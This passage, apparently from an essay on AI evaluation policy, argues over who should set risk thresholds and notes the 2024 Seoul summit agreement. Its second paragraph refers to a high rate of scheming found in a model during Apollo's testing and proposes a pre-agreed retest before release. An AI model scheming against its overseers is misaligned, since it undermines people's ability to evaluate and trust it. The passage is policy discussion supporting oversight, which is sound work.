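Whoever sets the threshold also chooses the ratio. When a company sets it, the company decides how much risk everyone else will bear, and it can change the number later. The British institute thinks governments have a significant role in setting thresholds, as 27 countries and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Evaluators could properly advise on where to set a threshold, since they know what their tests can detect. Advice given before any result exists is also harder to mistake for a campaign against one product.

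Apollo and Anthropic could have used a more modest version, agreeing before the first test that a high rate of scheming would lead to a second test, on the final model, before release. They would not have needed to agree on how much risk was acceptable, and Anthropic would have known in May what Apollo found out only later.
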